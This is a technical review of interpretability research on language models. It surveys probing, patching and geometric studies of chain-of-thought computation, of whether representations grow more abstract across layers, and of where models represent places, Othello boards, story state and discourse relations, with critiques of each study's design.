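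In practice, a chain of thought helps a lot. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorted MATH problems by the number of equations, as a rough measure of how many steps they need. Without a chain of thought, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with seven or more, but with a chain of thought it stayed between 82% and 88%. Problems with more equations may be harder in other ways, but those difficulties should also have lowered accuracy with a chain of thought.

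In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) traced when intermediate results appear inside the model. In one problem, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model must find A. It writes B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. The researchers trained a linear probe at every token and layer to read the value of each variable, and tested it on sums that were not in its training data.

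Before the chain began, the best probes in nine models were right 29% to 67% of the time for B and 18% to 26% for A. Five models had exactly the same score for A, 17.8%, which suggests that the probe was just predicting the most common digit. During the chain, accuracy rose above 93% for both variables in every model, usually a few tokens before the model wrote the value. When a problem included a variable that wasn't needed for the answer, the probe never predicted its value reliably, so the model doesn't seem to compute every value it could.

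Kudo and colleagues also replaced hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B with states from another problem. Replacing states within the chain of thought often changed the final answer, especially at the most recent steps, while replacing them at the original problem had little effect. The design partly explains this result, because the researchers kept the chain's text fixed up to the token they were testing, so by the last step the model only had to add 1 and 5. The probes are better evidence that the model hadn't computed A before it began to write. Kudo and colleagues note that on easier tasks, such as questions about sports, other researchers could predict the answer from hidden states before the chain began.

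Different layers still process different information within each written step. In *Exploring Layer Activation Dynamic of CoT via Knowledge Probe*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four models solve maths and physics problems by listing keywords, stating a theorem and then calculating. The middle to late layers encoded the theorem's content, while information from the keywords gathered at the final token in later layers.

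Chain of thought also lets people read some of the intermediate steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures how much computation remains hidden as the length of the longest sequence of dependent operations between two readable points, such as written tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts an upper limit of 21,235 on this length for Gemma 4 26B with a text of 256,000 tokens. For DiffusionGemma, a related model that revises its text over up to 48 passes, the limit is 23,571 if people can read its intermediate drafts and 608,016 if they can't.

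## Whether representations grow more abstract with depth

A common view is that early layers represent words and grammar, and each later layer represents something more general. To test this, we need a way to measure how abstract a representation is, because counting the layers a problem uses doesn't show what kind of information they hold.

### A test for abstraction

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) defines abstraction as conceptual invariance. Take a concept such as "antonym" and a set of changes that leave it intact, such as switching the prompt from English to French. A representation $f$ is abstract to the extent that

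$$f(t(x)) \approx f(x)$$

for every prompt $x$ that expresses the concept and every such change $t$. Invariance alone isn't enough, because a layer that produced the same vector for every prompt would pass. The representation also has to differ between concepts. Exact equality would be too strict, since two different prompts almost never give identical hidden states. In practice, researchers check whether prompts that share a concept have similar states despite different wording, or whether a probe trained on one vocabulary works on another.

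The result depends on the concept. The same paper found stable representations of "antonym" and "category", but not of "previous" or "next".

### Rules shared across vocabularies

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tested invariance with patterns of repeated words, mainly in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. The sequences "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the rule ABBA but share no words. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule and the first three words of another. The researchers trained a linear probe on one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The probe had to identify which of six rules a prompt followed, using only what a single layer adds to the residual stream.

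The probe was most accurate in the middle layers. At about the same depth, a similar probe for the last visible word became less accurate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about words into information about rules.

A probe can't transfer between vocabularies by recognising words, so successful transfer is good evidence of an abstract representation. But the six rules come in pairs that begin the same way, such as AABA and AABB. A probe that detected only the repetition in the unfinished example could narrow the choice to two rules and be right half the time, compared with one time in six by guessing. Only accuracy above 50% would show that a layer adds information about the whole rule.

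This kind of probe misses information that a layer passes on unchanged, so word accuracy can drop without the model losing the words. The full hidden state in a middle layer may contain both the word and the rule.

The researchers also used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of states have the same pattern of similarities. The score is near 1 if prompts that are close together in one vocabulary have counterparts that are close together in the other. This score also rose in the middle layers. But some of the rules used for this measurement had three words and others had four, so the patterns could have matched partly because of prompt length.

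To find out which parts of the model matter for reasoning, Zhang and colleagues ranked its attention heads, then removed them one after another and measured accuracy on GSM8K. For the ranking, they recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token the model generated for ten problems, then analysed the heads in pairs. A head scored high on "composition" when the pair's next values depended on information available only from both heads together, and high on "preservation" when they depended on information that either head alone carried. High composition scores were most common in the middle layers, while high preservation scores were more common near the first and last layers.

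In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing the composition heads first lowered accuracy most, removing random heads lowered it less, and removing the preservation heads first lowered it least. In the other four models, removing composition heads first also lowered accuracy more than removing preservation heads first, and usually more than removing random heads.

This ranking partly sorts heads by depth, so the experiment can't separate the effect of composition from the effect of being in a middle layer. Comparing the composition heads with random heads from the same layers would be a better test. The length of a head's output also doesn't show what information the output contains, and GSM8K accuracy can fall for many reasons. Removing these heads shows that they matter for arithmetic problems, but not that the model solves those problems with the rule representations that the probes found.

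The researchers also skipped whole layers, and skipping the middle ones again tended to have the largest effects on later layers. But the composition heads were in early to middle layers in Qwen3-4B, spread over a wider range in Qwen3-14B, and scattered in Gemma. Zhang and colleagues count any concentration away from the outermost layers as support for their account, so the agreement across models is weaker than it sounds.

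### From words to roles and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used patching to separate a word from its role in a rule. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of an ABA or ABB rule and an unfinished third, which it completed correctly 95% of the time. The examples "cat dog cat" (ABA) and "dog cat cat" (ABB) both end in "cat", but it repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. If copying the model's state at the final "cat" from one prompt to the other changes its answer to fit the other rule, the state must carry the role, because the word is the same. For comparison, the researchers also kept the rule fixed and swapped the words in the unfinished example.

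Yang and colleagues found three stages. In early layers, attention heads compare the words in each example and record the role of its last word. In middle layers, other heads use these roles to predict the role of the missing word. In later layers, a third group of heads finds the word that fills this role. The abstract steps they found therefore come before the end of the network, as we would expect in a model that has to output a particular word.

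Abstract representations can form in early layers. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on a similar task, using the settings of GPT-2 Small. Heads in the first layer recorded a word's role regardless of which word it was. Across the middle layers, the state at the final position gradually rotated towards the correct output word. Probes trained on one rule and tested on the other detected a word's role in early layers and the correct answer in later ones.

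Li and Webb also show that a model can answer correctly without an abstract representation of the rule. They swapped the average states for the two roles and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. With two rules and a vocabulary of 100 words, the model could complete new prompts but switched only 5% of the time. With ten rules and the same vocabulary, the training data was more varied, which made word-based shortcuts less useful, and the model switched 95% of the time.

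The same range of layers can also hold both abstract and format-specific representations. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models examples of seven concepts, including antonyms and plurals. The prompts were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, or multiple-choice questions in English. They selected one group of attention heads for their effect on the answer and another for representing a concept similarly in all three formats. The two groups were in similar layers but shared at most four of their top 20 heads.

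They summed each group's outputs into a vector and added it to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B as the model was about to translate "salty" into French. When the vector from the heads with the largest effect on answers came from English open-ended prompts, it raised the probability of the antonym "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from the same heads mainly raised the probability of French word pieces when it came from French prompts, and of an opening bracket when it came from multiple-choice prompts. The vector from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when it came from English open-ended prompts, 54 points when it came from French prompts, and 35 points when it came from multiple-choice prompts.

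Opiełka and colleagues chose the second group for its stability across these formats, so its higher similarity scores partly result from that choice. The steering results are better evidence because they test the vectors' effect on a different prompt. They also show that a layer can contain more than one level of abstraction, since heads at the same depth can represent "antonym" in general or "antonym in a multiple-choice question".

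### Items, relations and analogies

In a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher used probes to compare kinds of meaning that involve one, two or four items. For single items, the probes predicted 20 properties, such as whether the object is edible, from texts as short as "An apple". For relations, they predicted how likely an object is to appear in a scene, how related two objects are, or whether an animal would eat a food. For analogies, the task was to distinguish "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" from versions with some words swapped.

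In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the probes did best at layers 2–7 for single items, 8–12 for relations and 10–15 for analogies. This supports a gradual rise in abstraction over the first half of the network. The evidence is weaker for the step from relations to analogies, because their peaks were only about two layers apart on the same set of fifty analogies.

Most of these tests vary how many items the model has to combine rather than measuring invariance. Combining more items may take more layers simply because attention has to bring their information together first. The food test comes closest to measuring invariance. Its probe was trained on herbivores and tested on carnivores, or the reverse, and did better than chance, most clearly at layers 8–12.

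The researcher then added about 100 words of filler after the items and probed the last word of the filler. The probes could still recover the information, but they worked best in deeper layers. Placing the apple 100 words earlier doesn't make the label "is edible" more abstract, so the researcher interprets the shift as compression of earlier text, with some loss of detail, rather than abstraction. The layer where probes work best depends partly on how far information has to travel to reach the probed word, so comparisons between concepts should keep that distance the same.

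In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, accuracy on relations and analogies peaked twice, at layers 12–16 and again at layers 25–33. Qwen2.5-72B also had two peaks, but DeepSeek-V2.5 did not. In the Llama model, information from before the filler was most readable around layer 35, close to the second peak. The researcher suggests that the model may first process short phrases and then combine them with the wider context, but also offers other explanations. These results are preliminary because they come from a forum post and the researcher had not released the code.

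### Why middle layers give better features

Researchers also use hidden states as features for sorting, searching and grouping texts. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 such tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last layer, with average gains of 2% to 16%. The best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of many intermediate layers produces a small advantage by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the larger gains.

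These tasks reward some abstraction, because texts on the same topic should have similar representations even if their wording differs. But shared vocabulary can also help, so good performance doesn't directly prove that the representations are invariant to wording.

Skean and colleagues attribute the advantage to compression, which they measure with matrix-based entropy. They put the hidden states of a prompt's tokens in the rows of a matrix $Z$ and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives $p_i$, the share of the states' total squared length that lies along one main direction. In its simplest form, the entropy is

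$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If four tokens have vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, each share is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. If all four vectors point the same way, the entropy is 0. Entropy drops in the middle layers of the Pythia models, and it drops more in larger models. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers filter out unnecessary detail.

But this measure can fall without any token losing detail. If one of the four perpendicular vectors becomes ten times as long, it accounts for 100/103, or 97%, of the total squared length. The entropy then falls to 0.16, although the other three vectors haven't changed.

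Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, show that something very similar happens in real models. In early layers, the vector at the marker that opens the text grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If $c$ is the marker's squared length divided by the total squared length of all other tokens, they prove that the share of the largest direction is at least

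$$\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the marker. With $c = 99$ and no alignment, the largest direction has at least 99% of the total. To test the cause, the researchers removed what the first feed-forward block of Llama3-8B adds at the marker. Entropy in later layers stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

The marker comes before all the text, so its hidden state is the same for every prompt. A drop in entropy caused by the marker therefore isn't evidence that the model has replaced words with more abstract content.

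The marker could still affect how the model processes the text. In middle layers, many heads attend mostly to it but take almost no information from it, which limits how much information the other tokens exchange. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use this to propose three phases. Tokens mix broadly in roughly the first 20% of layers, the states are compressed and mix little until about 85% of the way through the model, and the last layers refine the prediction using more local attention. Compression may not be essential, however. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found the three phases in a standard transformer but suggests that gated attention, which controls how much each head passes on, can reduce or remove the sharp compression phase.

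Comparing linear probes with the logit lens on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, helps explain why the last layer isn't the best source of features. The probes did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network and then got worse. In sufficiently large models, logit lens accuracy stayed mostly flat until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply. The middle layers already hold useful information about the answer, and the later layers make it usable for predicting the next token.

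Results from image models suggest that the late decline in feature quality depends on the training task. Skean and colleagues found that feature quality kept rising up to the last layers in four image transformers that don't predict an image piece by piece. Quality peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token. The models also differ in other ways, but these results are evidence against a general rule that deep transformers lose useful features in their last layers.

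### When representations expand or contract

Another geometric measure, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many independent directions the hidden states vary along. Points on a curved sheet have an intrinsic dimension of two even if the sheet is in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated it from the distances between each state and its neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$, so

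$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}$$

where $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ratio of 1.41 gives two dimensions, and a ratio of 1.07 gives about ten.

They applied this to the last tokens of 20-token passages in five 32-layer models. Intrinsic dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 in four of them, and from layer 17 to 23 in OPT. The peak disappeared when they shuffled the words, so it depends on meaningful text.

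This peak coincides with a change in what probes could read from the models' states. As the peak began, the states lost information about sentence length and which words the sentence contained. Probes for word order, whether the sentence made sense, sentiment, and toxic language reached roughly their best accuracy during the peak and then stayed nearly flat. After the peak, information about individual words became easier to read again, probably because the models were preparing their output.

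In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found that the middle layers best predict people's brain responses to language, and that how well a layer predicts them closely tracks its intrinsic dimension. This suggests that the middle layers hold general information about language, but it doesn't show which concepts they represent.

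Zhang and colleagues report the opposite, that intrinsic dimension drops in the middle layers, and also interpret this as a sign of abstraction.

| Measure | What it compares | Middle layers | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-based entropy | Tokens within one prompt | Low | Skean and colleagues |
| Intrinsic dimension | Last tokens of separate passages | High | Cheng and colleagues |
| Intrinsic dimension | Tokens generated while solving maths problems | Low | Zhang and colleagues |

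The two results on intrinsic dimension probably differ because the studies used different data. Cheng and colleagues used samples of 10,000 passages from books, websites and Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues used up to 30 generated tokens from each of 50 maths problems, so many of their states came from the same solution. The models are a less likely explanation, since the studies included the closely related Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A high or low dimension is not a reliable sign of abstraction without a separate test of what the states represent.

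### A peak in the middle or a steady rise

If abstraction rises steadily, the last layers should hold the most abstract representations. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes the later layers as the most abstract, but in its tests of five models, the best layer for reading the quality of an answer was 56–70% of the way through the model. Jin and colleagues propose that harder concepts become readable in deeper layers, which also fits a steady rise, though difficulty and abstraction aren't the same.

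*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves that in deep linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps of ordinary ones, adding layers makes the final hidden layer more abstract if the training targets are more abstract than the inputs. An image classifier meets this condition because one label, such as "dog", covers many different pictures. A language model usually has to predict a particular next token, so there is less reason to expect its last layer to be the most abstract. The proof doesn't cover transformers. The targets also can't be the whole explanation, because some of the image models whose features improved up to the last layer were trained without labels.

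*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* found that the average update per layer shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers in the model. Only the first and last layers turn the hidden state by nearly a right angle. This also fits gradual refinement better than a strict hierarchy, in which deeper models would use their extra layers to build higher-level structures. However, a small update can still add an important abstract feature.

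The view that abstraction rises steadily with depth explains why items, relations and analogies appear in that order in the first half of Llama-3.2-3B. The view that abstraction peaks in the middle layers better explains why features are stronger there, why Llama3-70B goes from representing roles back to representing words, and why information about individual words recovers in late layers. Neither view predicts the two peaks in Llama-3.3-70B.

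Where a model forms an abstract representation is a separate question from where a probe can still read it. The evidence suggests that language models form many such representations by around the middle layers and keep them in the residual stream while later layers add information about the next token. That would explain why the accuracy of probes for meaning can stay flat while later layers' representations become less useful as general-purpose features. A clearer experiment would test one model on rules of increasing complexity, with new vocabulary and the same distance to the probed token each time, and then patch the rule representations to see whether the model uses them. It would cover only short patterns, so it would not show whether deeper layers represent the content of a whole story.

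## Discourse, narrative and world state in deeper layers

Rules such as ABBA capture little of what a reader takes from a story: how its sentences connect, who does what and who knows about it, how the mood changes, and where everything is. If information about a reasoning task levels off around the middle of a network, the deeper layers might specialise in this wider content. If so, probes for this content should keep improving in layers beyond the point where probes for the task level off, and changing the model's internal representation of it should change what the model writes.

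Some of this content is facts learned in training, such as where Rome is, and some changes as the text goes on, such as where a character has left her keys. A model can store Rome's location without tracking anyone who travels there, so success with fixed facts is weak evidence that a model can track a changing scene.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether models represent where places are and when things happened. They collected six sets of names and titles, including about 39,600 places around the world, 37,500 historical figures and 28,400 newspaper headlines. For each layer of several Llama-2 and Pythia models, they trained a linear regression to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date, from the hidden state at the last token of the name or title.

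Probe accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, with a similar pattern in all six datasets. At 60% of the depth of Llama-2-70B, the probes explained 91% of the variation in the location of places around the world and 75% in headline dates, but only 36% in the location of places within New York City. Small neural networks did hardly better than the linear probes. Accuracy for places and dates therefore levels off at about the same depth as it does for many reasoning tasks, which doesn't suggest a special role for the deepest layers.

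The probes might succeed even if the model stored only which country a place is in. A regression could learn the centre of each country from its training data and assign every French town to the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations fell closer to its true location than its own prediction. Random guessing gives 0.5. In Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was trained without the country being tested. The predictions tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. They call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, since it could still be combining memberships in regions that don't follow national borders.

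The researchers also found individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probes. In Llama-2-7B, fixing the activation of one such neuron in layer 19 of 32 at a range of values changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. Switching off a location neuron in layer 20 made the model much worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes. These examples show that the model uses some of this information in layers just past the midpoint, but the examples are few, and the researchers picked the texts where switching off a neuron harmed predictions most.

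### The board in Othello models

In the board game Othello, a move can flip discs placed much earlier, so a model has to update the state of the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves such as "E3", without showing it a board or the rules. After it trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the model's size as 25 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

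Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that a linear probe works almost perfectly if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong. The first three probes were applied to a model trained on random games, and the last to one trained on championship games. Nanda and colleagues number their layers from zero, so the "mine or yours" column may be offset by one layer.

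| Layer | Linear, black or white | Neural network, black or white | Linear, mine or yours | Neural network, black or white (championship) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.1 | 12.8 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 12.4 |

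The linear probe for black or white has a misleading plateau. Its error changes little from the second layer on, although the "mine or yours" probe shows that the model is still computing the board state in those layers. "My" discs are black on Black's turns and white on White's, so a probe can recover the colour only by combining a disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

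With suitable probes, the board in the random-game model gets easier to read up to the seventh of eight layers. But the model's task requires some information about the board, because the board determines which moves are legal. The most readable layer also depends on training. In a model with the same design, trained on about 112,000 championship games, it was layer 4. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can recover the board even from a one-layer model, so much of this information doesn't need a deep network.

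Othello provides the strongest evidence that a model uses such a state. Li and colleagues altered the hidden states at the latest move until the probe decoded one disc as the opposite colour, and repeated this in every layer from the fourth up. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so memorised positions from training can't explain the result.

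Nanda and colleagues got similar results just by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They had to do this in several layers, possibly because later layers can still use information about the original board from earlier layers.

However, the model can reach its answer at an earlier layer than the one where its world state becomes fully readable. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the logit lens showed all the legal moves at an earlier layer than a probe could read every square correctly. Each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so the model may have a shortcut that doesn't require the whole board. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11.

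### Objects and beliefs in stories

Models track the state of a scene in ordinary text differently. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models texts that describe the contents of seven boxes and then describe objects being added, removed or moved. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, which the model has to complete by naming what is in the box.

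In CodeLlama-13B, the hidden state at the last token holds the contents of the box named in the last sentence and some record of which objects the text has mentioned, but no complete map of all seven boxes that a linear probe can read. To test whether the model keeps a running list of every box, the researchers trained a linear probe on this state for each of 100 objects to predict which box held that object. For objects the text had mentioned, accuracy stayed below 0.3 at every layer, compared with about 0.12 by chance. Probes that only had to predict whether an object was in the box named in the last sentence reached almost 0.9, where chance is 0.5. Other probes detected whether the text had mentioned an object at all.

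Tang and colleagues found no sign that the model works through the changes to that one box layer by layer. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in lower layers than its final contents. Instead, probes for the earlier contents did best around the same layers as probes for the final contents but were less accurate, as we would expect if they were picking up the overlap between the two.

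Patching suggests that the model looks up the answer when it needs it. Attention heads in the early layers link an object to its box. Heads in the middle layers pass on where in the text the right object appeared, and heads in the later layers use that position to fetch the object's name. Copying the position information from another prompt into the middle layers made the model name the object at the other position. When an object is removed, the model attaches a tag that suppresses the object's name regardless of the box. This tag causes predictable mistakes, and cancelling it fixed some of them.

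The looped models that follow chains of stored facts work through intermediate results in order, as do some small models trained to track shuffles. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently because every possible answer appears in the text, so the models can search for the answer instead of calculating it. That would also explain the contrast with Othello, where the list of moves doesn't show which discs flip.

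*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) found that a model tracks characters' beliefs by looking back in a similar way. In the test stories, two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without the other knowing. The model labels the characters, objects and states by their order in the text. When asked what a character believes, it retrieves the label for the right state and uses it to fetch the word. If one character can see what the other does, a further lookup updates the observer's beliefs. Interventions on the hidden states support each step. In both studies, the model leaves information at earlier positions and retrieves it to answer a question, rather than keeping a running account of the story in the deepest layers.

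### Links between sentences

A discourse relation is a link, such as cause or contrast, between two parts of a text. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, studied sentences in which "so" or "yet" decides whether the missing word is "able" or "unable". After "She trained all year", for example, "so" calls for "able" and "yet" for "unable". The researchers also used verbs with a negative meaning and added "not" to some sentences, which reverses the answers, so the model couldn't choose the right answer from the connecting word alone.

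In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing the state at "so" or "yet" with one from the opposite sentence changed the answer in the early to middle layers but not in the later ones. Replacing the state at the end of the prompt had little effect until around layer 15, when it started to change the answer. Information about the link therefore reaches the end of the prompt by about the middle layer, roughly where information about many reasoning tasks levels off.

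Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the higher layers mainly pass on the decision, and write that swapping activations there can't reverse it. That may be true of swapping a single attention block's output, but not of swapping the full hidden state at the last token. After the top layer, that state alone determines the prediction, so replacing it must produce the other sentence's answer. The experiment also covers only within-sentence links signaled by an explicit word, and its test set has at most 30 sentence pairs.

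*Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (Eichin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range, with 17 discourse relations in 13 languages and 23 models. Its probes used how strongly the tokens in two passages attend to one another, rather than hidden states. The best probe identified the relation about 58% of the time, compared with 48% for a smaller model the researchers trained specifically for this task. Probes generalised across languages most clearly in the intermediate layers.

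Each layer computes its own attention scores, so information can't stay readable in them just because the residual stream carries it. That makes a peak in attention scores at the intermediate layers more informative than a similar peak in hidden states. But the study didn't intervene on the attention scores, so it doesn't show that the models use these patterns to understand the relations.

### Coherence, parallels and mood

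Readers of a story also notice when an event contradicts something much earlier. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested language models for this with 25 pairs of short stories. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger after the story has described her either as a strict vegetarian or as someone who never worries about her diet. Linear probes at the end of the critical sentence distinguished the incoherent version from the coherent one with accuracy reaching 85% in Llama-3.1-8B and 94% in the 70B model. The best layers tended to be in the middle to upper part of the network.

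By the end of the story, accuracy had fallen to 67% in the 8B model and 82% in the 70B model. The models seem not to carry a clear signal of the contradiction forward to the last token, though they might still be able to retrieve it from the earlier sentence. Most models' ratings also barely reflected the contradiction when they were prompted to score the stories' coherence on a seven-point scale. Qwen2.5-7B gave both versions an average of 6.6, while Llama-3.1-70B gave the coherent stories 6.5 and the incoherent ones 4.6.

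The probes may have detected surprise instead of contradiction. To check, de Langis and colleagues used a third version in which someone had mistaken Mary for a vegetarian, so the cheeseburger is unexpected but makes sense. Even at the best layer, probes distinguished this version from the incoherent one only 58% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 64% in the 70B model. The researchers take this as a sign that the models mainly register unexpected events.

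Their other results don't fully fit that explanation. If the probes had detected surprise, they should have distinguished the explained cheeseburger from the ordinary one, but they were right only 48% and 54% of the time. With 50 stories at most, the standard error from chance alone is 7 points, and picking the best of up to 80 layers raises the scores. The experiment is too small to establish what the probes detect, and it didn't test whether changing the hidden states changes the ratings.

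Stories can also share a plot or a moral without sharing a topic. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, trained probes on Llama 3 models to rank stories by whether they illustrate the same proverb as a given story. A perfect ranking scores 1. Probes on single layers scored 0.33 to 0.35, and a probe that combined all layers scored 0.35. These scores don't show that deeper layers represent a story's moral any better than early ones. Asking the Llama models directly gave similar scores, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82. Nobody outside the companies that built those two models can probe their layers.

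McGovern and colleagues also studied passages with parallel wording in the Latin sermons of Augustine. The score did rise with depth, from about 0.74 in the first three layers of the 1B model to 0.93 or more around layers 8 and 9 of 16. But a ranking based only on the distance between passages scored 0.98. Parallel phrases are usually next to each other, so the probes could have succeeded by detecting that two states came from the same part of the sermon.

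This also weakens the comparison behind the paper's title. The Llama models scored only about 0.18 when asked to rank the passages, which McGovern and colleagues interpret as a failure to use what they know. However, the probes had access to distance because they read states from a run over the whole sermon. The prompted models mostly lacked that information, since the prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove clues from their position.

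*The Shape of Stories Inside Neural Networks*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, tracks emotion through stories. A model read stories and rated six emotions after each sentence, including fear, sadness and happiness, and its ratings rose and fell with the plot. The researchers also recorded the hidden state at the last token of each sentence and described the story as a path through these states. They didn't compare layers or alter the states, so the work gives no evidence about where a model represents mood or whether it uses the representation. The path could also reflect the emotional words in each new sentence rather than a mood carried over from earlier ones. To test this, researchers could end a happy story and a sad one with the same neutral sentence and check whether the states still differ.

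### Word class and topic words in BERT

Two other studies often cited on this topic examine BERT, a small encoder model that reads the whole text at once and was trained to fill in missing words. BERT's upper layers don't have to prepare a prediction of the next token at every position, so they are a poor guide to the upper layers of models that write text.

Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or other. A linear probe on BERT's last layer classified 94% of them correctly, compared with 47% for a probe on random vectors. They probed no other layer, so the study can't show that narrative content is specific to the deeper layers.

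The random vectors are also an easy baseline to beat. Always answering "other" would score 70%. Pronouns make up 60% of the character labels, so a probe could do well by recognising "he" and "she". All 25 examples of causality come from seven words, such as "therefore" and "because", and only eight of the examples were in the test set. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that their labels overlap with word classes, and leave a baseline that uses only word class to later work. Without that baseline, the result is weak evidence that the probe detects narrative rather than grammar.

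*Exploring Narrative Clustering in Large Language Models* (2025) compared BERT's layers using stories that GPT-4 wrote in different styles. In later layers, stories with the same content formed increasingly tight and separate groups, while stories in the same author's style hardly did. This is the most direct support for the view that narrative content belongs to the later layers, but retellings usually share many names, places and objects. Those shared words could produce the groups even if the layers don't represent the plot.

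Topic alone doesn't seem to need deep layers either. *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (2019) found that BERT's early layers already group words by topic. Whole stories could group more tightly in deeper layers as each position takes in more of the surrounding text. Matching stories by proverb separates plot from topic better, and the layers of the Llama models hardly differed on that test.

### Accumulated context and copying

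The table compares where each kind of content is most readable and whether changing it affects the output.

| Content | Model | Most readable | Effect of changing it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places and dates | Llama-2 | Level from about the midpoint | Changes predicted decades | Gurnee and Tegmark |
| Othello board | Eight-layer game models | Layer 7 (random games) or 4 (championship games) | Changes predicted moves | Li and colleagues |
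| Contents of a box | CodeLlama-13B | Old and new contents at similar layers | Changes the object named | Tang and colleagues |
| Cause or contrast | Llama-3-8B | Layers 8–16 of 32 at "so" or "yet" | Changes the answer | Bhattacharyya and Wein |
| Discourse relations across languages | 23 models | Intermediate layers | Not tested | Eichin and colleagues |
| Incoherent event | Llama 3.1 and Qwen models | Middle to upper layers | Not tested | de Langis and colleagues |
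| Shared moral | Llama 3 | About equal in all layers | Not tested | McGovern and colleagues |
| Emotional course | Language model | Layers not compared | Not tested | Goodfire |
| Character, time, space, causality | BERT (encoder) | Only the last layer probed | Not tested | Bei and colleagues |

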